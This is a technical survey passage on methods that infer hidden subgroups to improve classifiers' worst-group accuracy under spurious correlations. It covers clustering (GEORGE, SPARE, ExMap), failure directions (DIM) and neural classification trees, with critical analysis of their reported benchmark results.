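Once the environments are pooled, the two datasets have the same distribution. In each, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images, only colour matches in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm given only the pooled data will therefore be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such pooled distribution, some other process produces the same data but makes at least one of the spurious features invariant.

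They also evaluated this on test images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL reached 67.2% accuracy when shape was invariant and 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, an earlier method that takes the true environments as input, reached 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases. To address this, their own method infers the environments from extra information about each example, such as its time or place.

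Clustering methods mostly do without such information. When they cluster within classes, they assume that whatever divides the members of a class is not what defines the class. This is reasonable on Waterbirds, since every image labelled "landbird" shows a landbird. The assumption fails in Lin and colleagues' example, where each class contains all four combinations of shape and colour. Even a perfect clustering would find these combinations in the same proportions in both cases. Weighting them equally would make both features useless, and the clusters don't show which feature the model should keep using.

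### Hidden stratification and GEORGE

A class label often covers several kinds of example, and a model can do well on the class as a whole but badly on one kind. Researchers call this problem *hidden stratification*. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) mention a well-known chest X-ray model that was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so diagnosis matters most for patients without one.

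The GEORGE method is based on the argument that if a model is more accurate on one group in a class than on another, its features must separate the two groups to some extent. If both groups had the same distribution of features, the final layer would treat them alike and the model would be equally accurate on both. A larger gap in accuracy means more separation.

This argument is reassuring about a group with low accuracy, but less so about several groups with similar accuracy. In the UrbanCars results above, the two cells that each break one correlation had accuracies of 90.2% and 88.4%, so the argument would allow their features to overlap by as much as 98%.

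GEORGE works as follows:

1. It trains a network on the class labels in the ordinary way.
2. It takes the features from the layer before the final one, separately for each class.
3. It reduces them to one or two numbers per image. One option is UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. The other is the *loss component*, which is the image's position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary.
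4. It fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to each class, tries every number of clusters from 2 to 10, and keeps the number with the best silhouette score.
5. It cuts each cluster into five pieces. A piece becomes a cluster of its own if this improves the silhouette score of its points and if it has at least a minimum size.
6. It trains a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keeps the version with the best accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

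The silhouette score of a point is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for a point in a compact, well-separated cluster.

The fifth step deliberately allows small extra clusters. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and that the missed clusters were frequently the rare groups on which the model did worst. The tests on the pieces are meant to remove clusters that only reflect noise.

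In the ISIC skin image dataset, about 48% of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. GEORGE separated these from the rest. In 70% of runs it also split the remaining benign images, so that at least 77% of the images in one cluster came from patients who had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. Nobody had specified that group in advance. Retraining did not improve performance on it. The AUC for telling its images from malignant ones was 0.875 with ordinary training and 0.876 with GEORGE. Group DRO with true labels also scored 0.875, so these images may be inherently hard to classify.

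On Waterbirds and CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues used the loss component and skipped the fifth step. They acknowledge that this essentially picks the images that the first network got wrong or nearly wrong. The two most cited results for GEORGE therefore come from a version that is closer to JTT than to a search for many groups and shares JTT's weakness. On CelebA, the cluster that best matched the blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of the cluster, with about 1,200 men among some 7,500 women. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, but Group DRO did better with the two classes as groups, and even with random groups within each class.

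Results improved substantially when Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, a network trained on a very large image collection. The best cluster then contained 68% of the blond men, and 93% of its members were blond men. Worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%, compared with 89.3% for true labels. But on the other three datasets, BiT features did worse than the original network's own features.

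### Other things to cluster

GEORGE clusters the features of a finished network. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, cluster the network's outputs after one or two epochs instead. Their method is SPARE, which did poorly in the 2026 UrbanCars comparison. It rests on an analysis of a small network that behaves almost linearly at the start of training. In that phase the contributions of the real feature and the shortcut to the output for class $c$ grow in proportion to

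$$\|v_c\|^2\, \frac{n_c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|v_s\|^2\, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}$$

where $\|v_c\|$ and $\|v_s\|$ are the strengths of the two features, $n_c$ is the size of the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ count the images with the shortcut in this class and in the other. For one UrbanCars shortcut the fractions are 0.5 and 0.45. The first contribution is the same for every image in a class, so differences in output within the class come mainly from the shortcut.

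If two shortcuts are equally strong, their contributions to the output should add up, because the network is nearly linear. Images that follow both would get 0.9 units, images that break one would get 0, and images that break both would get −0.9. Clustering the outputs could then isolate the worst group, but it would still merge the two groups that break only one correlation.

SPARE uses silhouette scores to choose the number of clusters in each class, then samples each image in proportion to $1/|V|^{\lambda}$, where $|V|$ is the size of its cluster. At $\lambda = 1$, all clusters in a class have equal total weight. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 or 3 when the silhouette score is below 0.9. They used $\lambda = 3$ on Waterbirds, which gives a cluster of 100 images a hundred times the total weight of a cluster of 1,000. The extra weight may compensate for minority images that were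 put in the wrong cluster.

They chose the epoch for clustering by comparing the clusters with group labels on the validation set. SPARE then reached 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, where it used features instead of outputs. (For UrbanCars they report a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, but the gaps they list imply 87.7%.)

They also ran SPARE without group labels on a part of ImageNet with nine broad classes. They inspected the clusters from a few early epochs and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified frogs on leaves. Retraining raised accuracy on the frog minority from 80.8% to 92.3%. All the accuracies they report for this minority are consistent with a test group of 26 images, so the gain would be three more images classified correctly.

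*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clusters heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to the network's prediction. To compute a heatmap, it passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and each unit divides its share among its inputs according to their contributions. It then shrinks the heatmaps of the validation images and clusters them across all classes at once. Combining the clusters with the class labels gives the groups for DFR. The idea is that a heatmap leaves out any feature, such as pose, that plays no part in the prediction.

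This should work best when shortcuts occupy different places in the image, as they do in UrbanCars. Chakraborty and colleagues compared heatmap clusters with feature clusters there, using the same refit for both:

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −8.2 | −14.2 | −69.0 |
| DFR, background labels only | −0.3 | −29.2 | −33.2 |
| DFR, labels for both | −4.6 | −5.4 | −14.2 |
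| Feature clusters with DFR | −7.0 | −15.4 | −63.4 |
| ExMap | −5.9 | −9.9 | −30.7 |

ExMap narrowed all three gaps and more than halved the largest, while feature clusters hardly changed the largest. Balanced validation images can't explain this result, because background labels alone doubled the object gap, which would not have happened if the refit had used those images. ExMap's result is probably the best evidence that clustering can help with two shortcuts, though its largest gap is still twice that of DFR with both labels. On digits with a colour shortcut, which covers the same pixels as the real feature, ExMap beat feature clusters by less than a point (72.5% against 71.7%).

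Another approach, *Domino* (2022), clusters images by both their appearance and the classifier's errors. It fits a mixture model to image embeddings, labels and the classifier's predictions. The embeddings come from a model similar to CLIP, so the clusters can be described in words. Images that look alike can fall into different clusters if the classifier handles them differently. *Domino* assumes that the images in a failing group look alike and that the classifier handles them similarly.

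*Debiasify* (2024) clusters each class using the features of one layer. Instead of balancing the clusters as groups, as some methods do, it trains the network so that every cluster has nearly the same distribution of features as the whole class. This should remove the differences between the clusters.

*Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (2021) weights clusters of features and tests the method on attributes that nobody had listed. On CelebA, the method was more accurate on average than Group DRO with gender labels when the test groups combined gender with each of 25 other attributes. It did less well on Waterbirds, where Chakraborty and colleagues list it at 71.3%, below the 76.8% they got with ordinary training.

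### A two-way split that might handle two shortcuts

*Let Samples Speak* splits each class into two groups by distance to the class centres, but uses the groups differently from the methods above. It averages the centres of the two groups with equal weight, so that the shortcut cancels out, and learns to rescale each feature so that every image moves towards this average. It then fits a new final layer on equal numbers of samples from the majority and the minority.

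The proof behind the split treats the real feature as having strength 1 and the shortcut strength $B$. If the shortcut matches the class with probability $\rho$, the split is correct when

$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

At $\rho = 0.95$ the shortcut has to be only about 5% stronger than the real feature.

We can extend this model to two equally strong shortcuts. As before, an image that breaks only one of them stays with the majority, but an image that breaks both joins the minority if $(2\rho - 1)B^2$ exceeds one half, so the minority would be exactly the worst group. With the UrbanCars proportions, averaging the two centres would also nearly cancel both shortcuts. If the shortcuts differ enough in strength, the split follows the stronger one. None of the paper's experiments uses a dataset built with two shortcuts, and in UrbanCars the minority's centre would depend on ten images per class.

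### Results and where they come from

Garg and colleagues list GEORGE at 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, and ExMap at 92.5% and 84.4%. They took all four figures from earlier papers. Read side by side, the numbers suggest that clustering heatmaps is far better than clustering features, but the methods also differ in what happens after clustering:

| Method | What it clusters | Second stage | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
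|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Loss component | Group DRO on training set | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| GEORGE with DFR | Features | Refit on validation set | None | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| ExMap | Heatmaps | Refit on validation set | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | Distance to class centres | Rescaling and refit | None | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| SPARE | Early outputs or features | Resampling of training set | Validation | 91.6% | 90.3% |
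| Class-balanced retraining | Nothing | Refit on half of validation set | None | 92.6% | 73.7% |

When Chakraborty and colleagues used the same second stage for feature clusters as for ExMap, the difference shrank to about one point on each dataset. The starting points also differed, since their ordinary network had 76.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before any repair, higher than GEORGE's final accuracy.

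In the last row, from the experiments of LaBonte and colleagues, a class-balanced refit on Waterbirds' balanced validation images does just as well without any clusters, so we can learn little about clustering from the Waterbirds results. The same caution applies to *Let Samples Speak*, which learns its rescaling on the validation set. If the class centres also come from that set, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the condition in its proof cannot hold.

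CelebA is more informative because its validation set is as skewed as its training set. On it, methods that refit on clusters reach 83% to 84%, about ten points above class balancing alone. Inferred groups seem to help where balancing the classes leaves the groups uneven, and the text datasets fit this pattern. *Let Samples Speak* beat class-balanced retraining on MultiNLI (73.1% to 64.7%) but not on CivilComments (79.5% to 80.4%). These gains are approximate because the experiments used different first networks.

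Copied figures can also hide differences in supervision. *Let Samples Speak* lists JTT as a method without group labels, at 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, but the settings behind those results were chosen on validation data with group labels. Yang and colleagues list GEORGE at 76.2% on Waterbirds and 54.9% on CelebA. The CelebA figure matches a run in which Sohoni and colleagues used true group labels to decide which version of the network to keep. Using the labels in the same way on Waterbirds would have given 83.8%.

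### Where clustering breaks

A clustering algorithm groups examples by how their features vary, and the largest variation in a class need not come from the shortcut. An attribute that divides a class into shares $p$ and $1 - p$, with centres a distance $d$ apart, contributes $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance. A shortcut that fails for 5% of the class, with the centres four standard deviations apart, contributes 0.76. A difference in pose that divides the class evenly contributes 1.0, even if the centres are only two standard deviations apart.

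Sohoni and colleagues split a dataset of handwritten digits into two classes, below five and five or above, and removed 95% of the eights. Clustering BiT features never isolated the eights, but clustering the network's own features did in 80% of runs. In 60% of runs, it also divided the sevens by handwriting style.

Rare groups have a further disadvantage, because large groups can absorb them. One class of UrbanCars has 3,610 images that follow both correlations, 190 that break only the background correlation, 190 that break only the object correlation, and 10, or 0.25%, that break both. Imagine that the features put these four cells at the corners of a square whose sides are six standard deviations long, so that they hardly overlap. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, minimises the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters. Merging two cells of sizes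 $n_1$ and $n_2$ adds

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\, d^2$$

to this total. With three clusters, the cheapest solution puts the ten images in with one of their neighbours, which adds only $9.5 \times 36 = 342$. Merging any two of the larger cells would add about 6,500 or more.

Using four clusters doesn't solve the problem, even though there are four cells. Giving the ten images their own cluster would reduce the total squared distance to the cluster centers by 342, while splitting the largest cell in half would reduce it by about 2,300, even though that split follows only noise. The ten images would get their own cluster only if the sides of the square were nearly 16 standard deviations long.

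If retraining gives the three clusters equal weight, the ten images, which make up a twentieth of their cluster, receive 1.7% of the total. Among images whose background and object indicate the same class, that class is still right for 95% of the weight, almost exactly what a perfect two-way split achieved with a weight of 20. With four clusters, two of which are halves of the majority, the ten images' share falls to 1.25%.

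Group DRO might not detect the problem either. With the accuracies from *Peel, Don't Whack*, the cluster that absorbed the ten images would have an error rate of about 14%, while the ten images themselves would have an error rate near 63%.

Sohoni and colleagues added the fifth step because they found that mixture models like GEORGE's also missed small clusters, even though these models can fit clusters of different sizes and so should be less prone to this. Whether that step would recover the ten images depends on the minimum cluster size. A low minimum keeps them but also lets in clusters of mislabelled images. When Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE with wrong labels, they had to discard small clusters. The method then worked only when each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest group had examples.

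The right number of clusters is also unknown, and silhouette scores are not a reliable way to choose it. If the score is averaged over the class's 4,000 images, the scores of ten images can change it by at most 0.005. The score can also favour the wrong features. On CelebA, it was lower for the BiT clusters than for the ordinary ones, so GEORGE's automatic selection would have rejected the BiT features, which raised worst-group accuracy to 87.3%.

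Setting the number of clusters by hand is also risky. On the digits with few eights, worst-group accuracy was 95.0% with 2 clusters per class, 96.3% with 5, 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100. A moderate excess of clusters did little harm there, but 100 per class did worse than ordinary training without clustering, which scored 93.9%.

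## Finding several groups by directions and by repeated splits

Clustering finds the largest differences within a class, whether or not they affect the model's predictions. Two other methods use the model's mistakes and losses to divide a class more than once. One extracts several directions from a feature space, and the other trains a network in rounds and splits the data again after each round.

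### One direction of failure per class

The direction-based design goes back to Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*. For each class, they take held-out images, record which ones the model gets right, and fit a linear separator between the right and the wrong ones. Let $x_i$ be the CLIP vector of image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the model classified the image correctly and −1 if it did not. The separator, a linear support vector machine, minimises

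$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - c_i(w^\top x_i + b)\big)$$

The first term favours a wide margin, the sum penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $C$ sets the balance between the two. The score $w^\top x + b$ ranks the images of the class from easy (high) to hard (low), so $-w$ is the direction of failure.

Jain and colleagues use CLIP's features instead of the network's own because a network that has memorised the few exceptions in its training data represents them differently from new exceptions. When they tried the network's features, the separator mostly reproduced the network's confidence and counted every training image as correctly classified.

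The method works well when a class has one main failure. In one test, a model learned to tell old faces from young ones on a training set with four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the separators flagged. Doubling the weight of the flagged training images raised accuracy on young men from 56.8% to 59.0% and on old women from 54.2% to 56.8%. These gains are small, but doubling the weight of the actual minority groups hardly did better (60.0% and 56.9%).

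The method also found a plausible shortcut that nobody had planted. In a collection of chest X-rays, 38% of the images without fluid around the lungs were taken in a position that can be used even when patients are too ill to stand. These images made up 55% of the model's errors in that class and 60% of the images the separator flagged.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a class may have several important failures and that their method finds only the most prominent one. How much this matters depends on how the failures are related. In UrbanCars, a separator could combine background and object in a single score, which would rank images that break both correlations as the hardest and mix the two milder groups together in the middle. In the "aquatic mammals" class of CIFAR-100, however, beavers and whales fail separately. If the five animals in that class were equally far apart in feature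 space, the direction from right to wrong predictions would have a cosine of about 0.6 with the direction of each failing animal, so it would rank both as hard without distinguishing them.

### Several directions from partial least squares

DIM (decomposition, interpretation and mitigation), a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, extracts several directions per class, one after another. Each image has a CLIP vector $\hat{x}$ and a second vector $z$ that describes how the model handled it during training. After every epoch, DIM records the loss, the logit (the network's raw output score) and whether the prediction was correct, so 50 epochs give 150 numbers per image.

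Partial least squares, a standard statistical technique, then looks for a direction $w_i$ in the image features and a direction $h_i$ in the training record that vary together as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{\|w_i\| = \|h_i\| = 1} \mathbb{E}[u_i v_i], \qquad u_i = w_i^\top \hat{x}_i, \quad v_i = h_i^\top z_i$$

The average runs over the images of one class. Next, the method subtracts what it has found from both sides:

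$$\hat{x}_{i+1} = \hat{x}_i - u_i \alpha_i, \qquad z_{i+1} = z_i - v_i \beta_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ come from regressing the features on $u_i$ and the record on $v_i$. Repeating this $n$ times gives $n$ directions. DIM assigns each held-out image to the direction on which it scores highest, measures the model's accuracy in each resulting group, and treats the groups with the lowest accuracy as the weak ones.

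DIM needs the whole training record because of the second subtraction. If $z$ contained only the final correctness, that subtraction would remove all of it after the first direction, and DIM could not find a second. DIM can therefore separate two groups reliably only if the model treats them differently at some point in training. This is promising for UrbanCars, where the network relies on the background first and comes to rely on the object as much in the second epoch.

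Zhang and colleagues did not test DIM on UrbanCars, but a small example gives an idea of what might happen. Suppose that breaking the background correlation raises an early loss by 1, and that breaking either correlation raises a later loss by 0.5. Partial least squares then finds one direction that is mostly background (0.97 background and 0.23 object) and another that is mostly object (−0.23 and 0.97). The four cells of one UrbanCars class get these scores:

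| Correlations broken | Images | Background direction | Object direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3,610 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Background only | 190 | 0.91 | −0.27 |
| Object only | 190 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Both | 10 | 1.14 | 0.71 |

DIM would separate the two milder groups. But the ten images that break both correlations score highest on the background direction, so they would join the 190 that break only the background correlation. The majority images score almost the same on both directions, so minor features would scatter them across the two groups, where they would outnumber all the other images. Each direction describes roughly one attribute, so assigning every image to a single direction fails to isolate the worst group, which is defined by a combination of two.

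Zhang and colleagues also have a version with soft labels, which keep an image's scores on all directions. In their soft form of Group DRO, each image's labels sum to one, so an image that belongs to two failing groups gets an average of the two groups' weights, which is never more than the larger one.

### How well DIM did

Zhang and colleagues tested DIM on subclasses instead of shortcuts. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes with five subclasses each, and they counted the two subclasses with below-median accuracy in each class as weak. DIM detected 57.5% of the weak subclasses, compared with 45.0% for the single-direction method of Jain and colleagues and 35.0% for *Domino*.

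The evaluation supplied the true number of subgroups, so picking two of the five at random would find 40% of the weak subclasses on average, or 16 of the 40, with a standard deviation of nearly three. DIM found 23, the single direction found 18 and *Domino* found 14, so only DIM was clearly better than guessing. A version of DIM that ignores the training record and takes the directions of greatest variation found 21, so the record added only two.

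On Breeds, a part of ImageNet with 13 classes of ten subclasses each, DIM detected 61.5%, the version without the training record 53.8%, the single direction 46.1%, and *Domino* 38.4%. All four figures are multiples of 1/13, which suggests that each class gave one result and that the training record made a difference in only one class.

They also compared the directions with CLIP's text vectors for the subclass names. DIM scored 22.97, *Domino* 12.20 and the single direction 3.06. The score is the sum of the absolute cosines, in per cent, so DIM's five directions had an average absolute cosine of about 0.046. A random direction in 512 dimensions, the size used by a common version of CLIP, has an expected absolute cosine of about 0.035. Because the score uses absolute values, a direction pointing away from whales also scores as well as one pointing towards them. These scores are therefore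 much weaker evidence than the detection rates.

The effect on accuracy was small when Zhang and colleagues only regrouped the existing images, and larger when they added new ones. The figures are averages over the 20 classes of CIFAR-100:

| Method | Worst subclass | Second worst | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.8% | 33.6% | 44.4% |
| JTT | 26.9% | 34.6% | 48.5% |
| Group DRO, groups from the single direction | 26.7% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
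| Group DRO, groups from *Domino* | 25.9% | 34.8% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO, groups from DIM | 27.2% | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Soft Group DRO, groups from DIM | 27.2% | 38.4% | 49.8% |
| Extra images chosen by the single direction | 33.7% | 41.9% | 53.1% |
| Extra images chosen by DIM | 35.6% | 45.1% | 54.7% |

With Group DRO, DIM's groups brought the worst subclass to 27.2%, compared with 26.9% for JTT, which isn't designed to find several groups. Each subclass has 100 test images, so the difference is about six images in 2,000. The soft version improved on JTT by nearly four points for the second-worst subclass.

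Adding images from an outside pool worked much better. Most of that gain didn't depend on finding several groups, because using the single direction gained more than eight of the nearly eleven points. The comparison lists no run with random additions, so it is unclear how much of either method's gain came from its choice of images.

Knowing the number of subgroups may not have mattered much. When Zhang and colleagues extracted three directions instead of five, the average accuracy of the two worst subclasses after adding images fell only from 40.35% to 39.22%. A bigger limitation is that every CIFAR-100 subclass has the same 500 training images, so the experiments don't test whether DIM can find a rare group. They also don't involve combinations of attributes. On Hard ImageNet, which does contain strong spurious correlations, DIM linked "balance beam" to children playing and "dog sled" to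 people skiing on snow, but Zhang and colleagues had no true groups to check these results against.

### Later work on directions and concepts

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) is closest to the idea of directions. It decomposes a frozen network's activations into non-negative concept vectors and uses gradients on held-out images to find the suspicious ones. It needs no bias labels, and suppressing these concepts substantially raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

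*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups errors by their cause. It applies to concept bottleneck models, which predict named attributes such as "dark skin" and then predict the class from those attributes alone. A wrong class usually results from a wrongly predicted attribute, so the method clusters misclassified images by the model's scores for the attributes that cause the most errors. This could in principle separate images with two wrongly predicted attributes from images with one. But training such a model normally requires attribute labels, so someone must already have listed the shortcut as an attribute.

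Another approach is to split the images in two in several feature spaces, since each space may reveal a different shortcut. CHORD, from *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), does this with the model's own features, a rescaled version of them, and the features of other pretrained networks. In each space, it flags the images that lie closer to another class's centre than to their own. It then keeps only those that it also flags using the model's own features and that return to their class once it suppresses the difference between the two parts of the split.

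An image that passes in two spaces can get about twice the weight of an image that passes in one, which would favour images that break two correlations. But CHORD pools all the flagged images into one minority at the end. As with *Let Samples Speak*, an image that breaks only one of two equally strong correlations would probably never enter that minority.

### How a neural classification tree divides the data

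The neural classification tree of Garg and colleagues keeps its divisions as part of the classifier. It starts with one node per class and splits every node in two after each round of training. If $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is the node of image $i$ in round $t$ and $\hat{\ell}_i^{(t)}$ is the node that the network predicts for it, then

$$\ell_i^{(t+1)} = 2\,\ell_i^{(t)} + d_i^{(t)}, \qquad d_i^{(t)} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{\ell}_i^{(t)} = \ell_i^{(t)} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

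Images that the network places correctly go to an "easy" child node, and the others go to a "hard" one. With two classes, there are two nodes in the first round, four in the second and eight in the third.

Take a landbird on water, with node 0 for landbirds and node 1 for waterbirds. The first round lasts only one to three epochs, so the network still follows the background:

| Round | Correct node | Predicted node | Next node |
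|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (landbird) | 1 (waterbird) | 2 × 0 + 1 = 1 (hard landbird) |
| 2 | 1 (hard landbird) | 1 (hard landbird) | 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 (hard, then easy) |

In the first round, predicting the correct node is the same as predicting the correct class, but in the second round the network can get the class right and the node wrong. If the network had predicted node 0, the node for easy landbird images, in the second round, the image would have gone to node 3, the node for landbird images that were hard in both rounds.

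Every node has its own small classifier, or head, which learns to tell the node's images from all others. From the second round on, a head takes its input from its parent's head. Easy heads are linear, while hard heads have an extra nonlinear layer, on the theory that conflicting images need richer features. Another loss term keeps training the parent heads so that the children's inputs stay useful. If fewer than 20 training images reach a hard node, the method merges that node with its easy sibling.

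For a new image, every head of the last round produces a score, and the highest score determines the node. Dividing the node number by $2^{T-1}$ and rounding down gives the class, where $T$ is the number of rounds. In a tree with two rounds, a landbird on water that scores highest at node 1 gets $\lfloor 1/2 \rfloor = 0$, so the prediction is "landbird". The prediction would be the same if node 0 scored highest. The user can also see from the node number whether the image resembles those that the first round got wrong, which most other methods can't show.

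### Whether separate heads help

Garg and colleagues justify the separate heads with a simple model. The real feature has strength $\mu_c$, the shortcut has strength $\mu_s$, and both come with bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 1. A single linear classifier has its lowest worst-group error when it ignores the shortcut. Two specialists, one for aligned and one for conflicting images, can both use the shortcut, because the specialist for conflicting images treats it as evidence for the opposite class. The difference in worst-group error is

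$$\Delta = \Phi(-\mu_c) - \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\mu_s^2 + \mu_c^2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\mu_c = 1$ and $\mu_s = 2$, this is 15.9% minus 1.3%, or 14.6 points.

But the specialists reach 1.3% only when the kind of image is known, and the tree has to infer it from the same two features. If all four groups are equally common, the shortcut gives no information about the class, so no classifier that doesn't know the group at test time can have an average error below 15.9%. The worst group's error is at least as high as the average, so in this model neither the tree nor any other such classifier can close the 14.6-point gap.

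The experiments also suggest that the heads matter less than retraining the whole network. The full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. Using linear heads everywhere reduced this to 86.0% and 83.8%, while freezing the rest of the network in the later rounds reduced it to 42.3% and 45.2%. Freezing the features lowers accuracy far more here than in DFR, probably because the tree's first round is so short that the network has barely learned the task.

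### Routing and accuracy

On Waterbirds, 82.2% of landbirds on water reached the hard landbird node in the second round, and 74.4% of waterbirds on land reached the hard waterbird node. On CelebA, 73.3% of blond men reached the hard blond node, but only 28.7% of women without blond hair reached the hard non-blond node. On the ISIC skin images, the hard benign node received 47.3% of the benign lesions without a coloured patch, while the easy node received 99.7% of those with one. Women without blond hair and benign lesions without a patch are each the larger group in their class, so they aren't the rare exceptions that hard groups usually are.

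These rates measure how much of a group reaches a node, not how pure the node is. On data with the training mix of Waterbirds, the hard landbird node would receive about 151 landbirds on water and up to 269 landbirds on land. For blond hair, Garg and colleagues report that 60.3% of blond men and 14.1% of blond women reach the main hard node in the third round. In the training mix, that would be about 840 men and 3,200 women, so blond women outnumber blond men, as they do in JTT's error set. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a large easy group can outnumber the real minority in a hard node. This does limited damage to the predictions, since a blond woman in the hard node still gets the right class.

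Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, with settings chosen without group labels. XRM, which makes a single two-way split, reached 88.1% and 89.1% in separate experiments. On the handwritten digits with few eights, the tree scored 93.7%, about the same as ordinary training (93.9%). On the skin images, its AUC was at most 0.005 higher than that of ordinary training, which is within the variation between runs.

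### Five colours in two branches

Colored MNIST is the best available test of whether the tree can find more than two groups per class, because its shortcut, colour, has more than two values. Garg and colleagues used a version with five classes of two digits each and five colours. In the training set, 99.5% of the images have the colour that belongs to their class. The other 270 fall into 20 groups of about 13 images each, one for every mismatched pair of class and colour. A model trained in the ordinary way relies entirely on colour. On the test set, where colour and class are unrelated, it classifies 20% of the images correctly overall and none in the worst group.

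A full division would give five groups per class, one for each colour, but in the second round the tree has only two nodes per class. Of the images whose colour matches their class, 98.7% go to the easy node, and 83.7% of the mismatched images go to the hard node. The hard node holds all four mismatched colours in roughly equal numbers, so the tree accurately separates matched from mismatched images but does not separate the mismatched colours from each other.

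Merging these four groups does little harm because they are about equally large and all need the same correction, which is to rely less on colour. In UrbanCars, by contrast, the minority groups differ greatly in size and some need opposite corrections.

The two-way split, however, leaves some of the correlation between colour and class in place. On this dataset, the tree resamples its nodes to equal size. Even if the split were perfect, half of each class's weight would go to its own colour and an eighth to each of the other four. Colour would then indicate the right class 50% of the time, compared with 20% if all 25 groups had equal weight. Giving the hard nodes four times the weight of the easy ones would remove the correlation, but the method cannot determine that the hard node contains four colours.

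The tree's worst-group accuracy on this dataset was 72.9%. Garg and colleagues list 76.4% for GEORGE, 74.5% for JTT and 78.5% for Group DRO with true labels, all of which they took from an earlier paper. The runs vary by two to five points, so the tree is not clearly worse than the others, but there is no evidence here that its structure helps when there are many groups.

### What the third round adds

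A third round gives each class four nodes, which would be enough for every combination of two binary shortcuts. The results of Garg and colleagues show little benefit from it:

| Dataset | Group | In the hard node, round 2 | In the main hard node, round 3 | Worst-group accuracy, rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 82.2% | 75.1% | 18.6%, 87.8%, 86.8% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 73.3% | 60.3% | 23.7%, 86.1%, 82.0% |
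| Digits with few eights | Eights | 71.4% | 44.7% | 80.8%, 94.4%, 93.0% |
| Colored MNIST | Mismatched colours | 83.7% | 83.0% (both hard nodes) | 0.0%, 72.3%, 71.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the second round. The third lowered worst-group accuracy slightly on all four datasets, although the differences are mostly within the variation between runs. Only the skin images gained from it, by a very small amount. (The tree can stop after the second round, by a rule that needs no group labels.)

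The additional nodes also didn't uncover new groups. Most landbirds on water and most blond men went to the node for images that were hard in the first round and easy in the second. The eights spread over several nodes, but they are a single group, so dividing them didn't help. On Waterbirds, two of the eight nodes received so few images in every run that the method merged them with their siblings.

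This may reflect the datasets more than the tree, since none of the five has two independent shortcuts. UrbanCars would be a better test, and in the ideal case the tree would give each of the four cells in a class its own node. After one epoch the network relies mainly on the background, so in each class the hard node would receive the 190 images that break only the background correlation and the ten that break both. If the network relied on the object in the second round, it would misclassify the images whose object conflicts with the class. The easy node would then split into 3,610 majority images and 190 that break only the object correlation, and the hard node would split into the 190 that break only the background correlation and the ten that break both.

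Two details of the method make this unlikely. The first is the length of the second round, which lasts up to 50 or 100 epochs, depending on the dataset. JTT's first model had probably memorised nearly all the exceptions in UrbanCars after 40 epochs, and a network that has memorised them makes no more mistakes for the tree to split on. The merged nodes on Waterbirds are consistent with this, since they show that the second round misplaced very few images there. The other detail is the minimum of 20 images per hard node. Even after a perfect split, this rule would merge the ten images that break both correlations with the 190 that break only the background correlation. A lower minimum would keep the two groups apart, but the head for the smaller group would have only ten images of its own to learn from.

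## Deciding which inferred group is worst, without labels

After dividing the data into inferred groups, a method must still identify the group on which the model performs worst, and it can get this wrong even when the groups are good. Rough groups can still be ranked well enough to be useful. The ranking also affects which model researchers keep. They usually train with many settings, save many versions of the network during training, and keep the version that performs best on its worst group. If they misidentify that group, they may discard the best model they trained.

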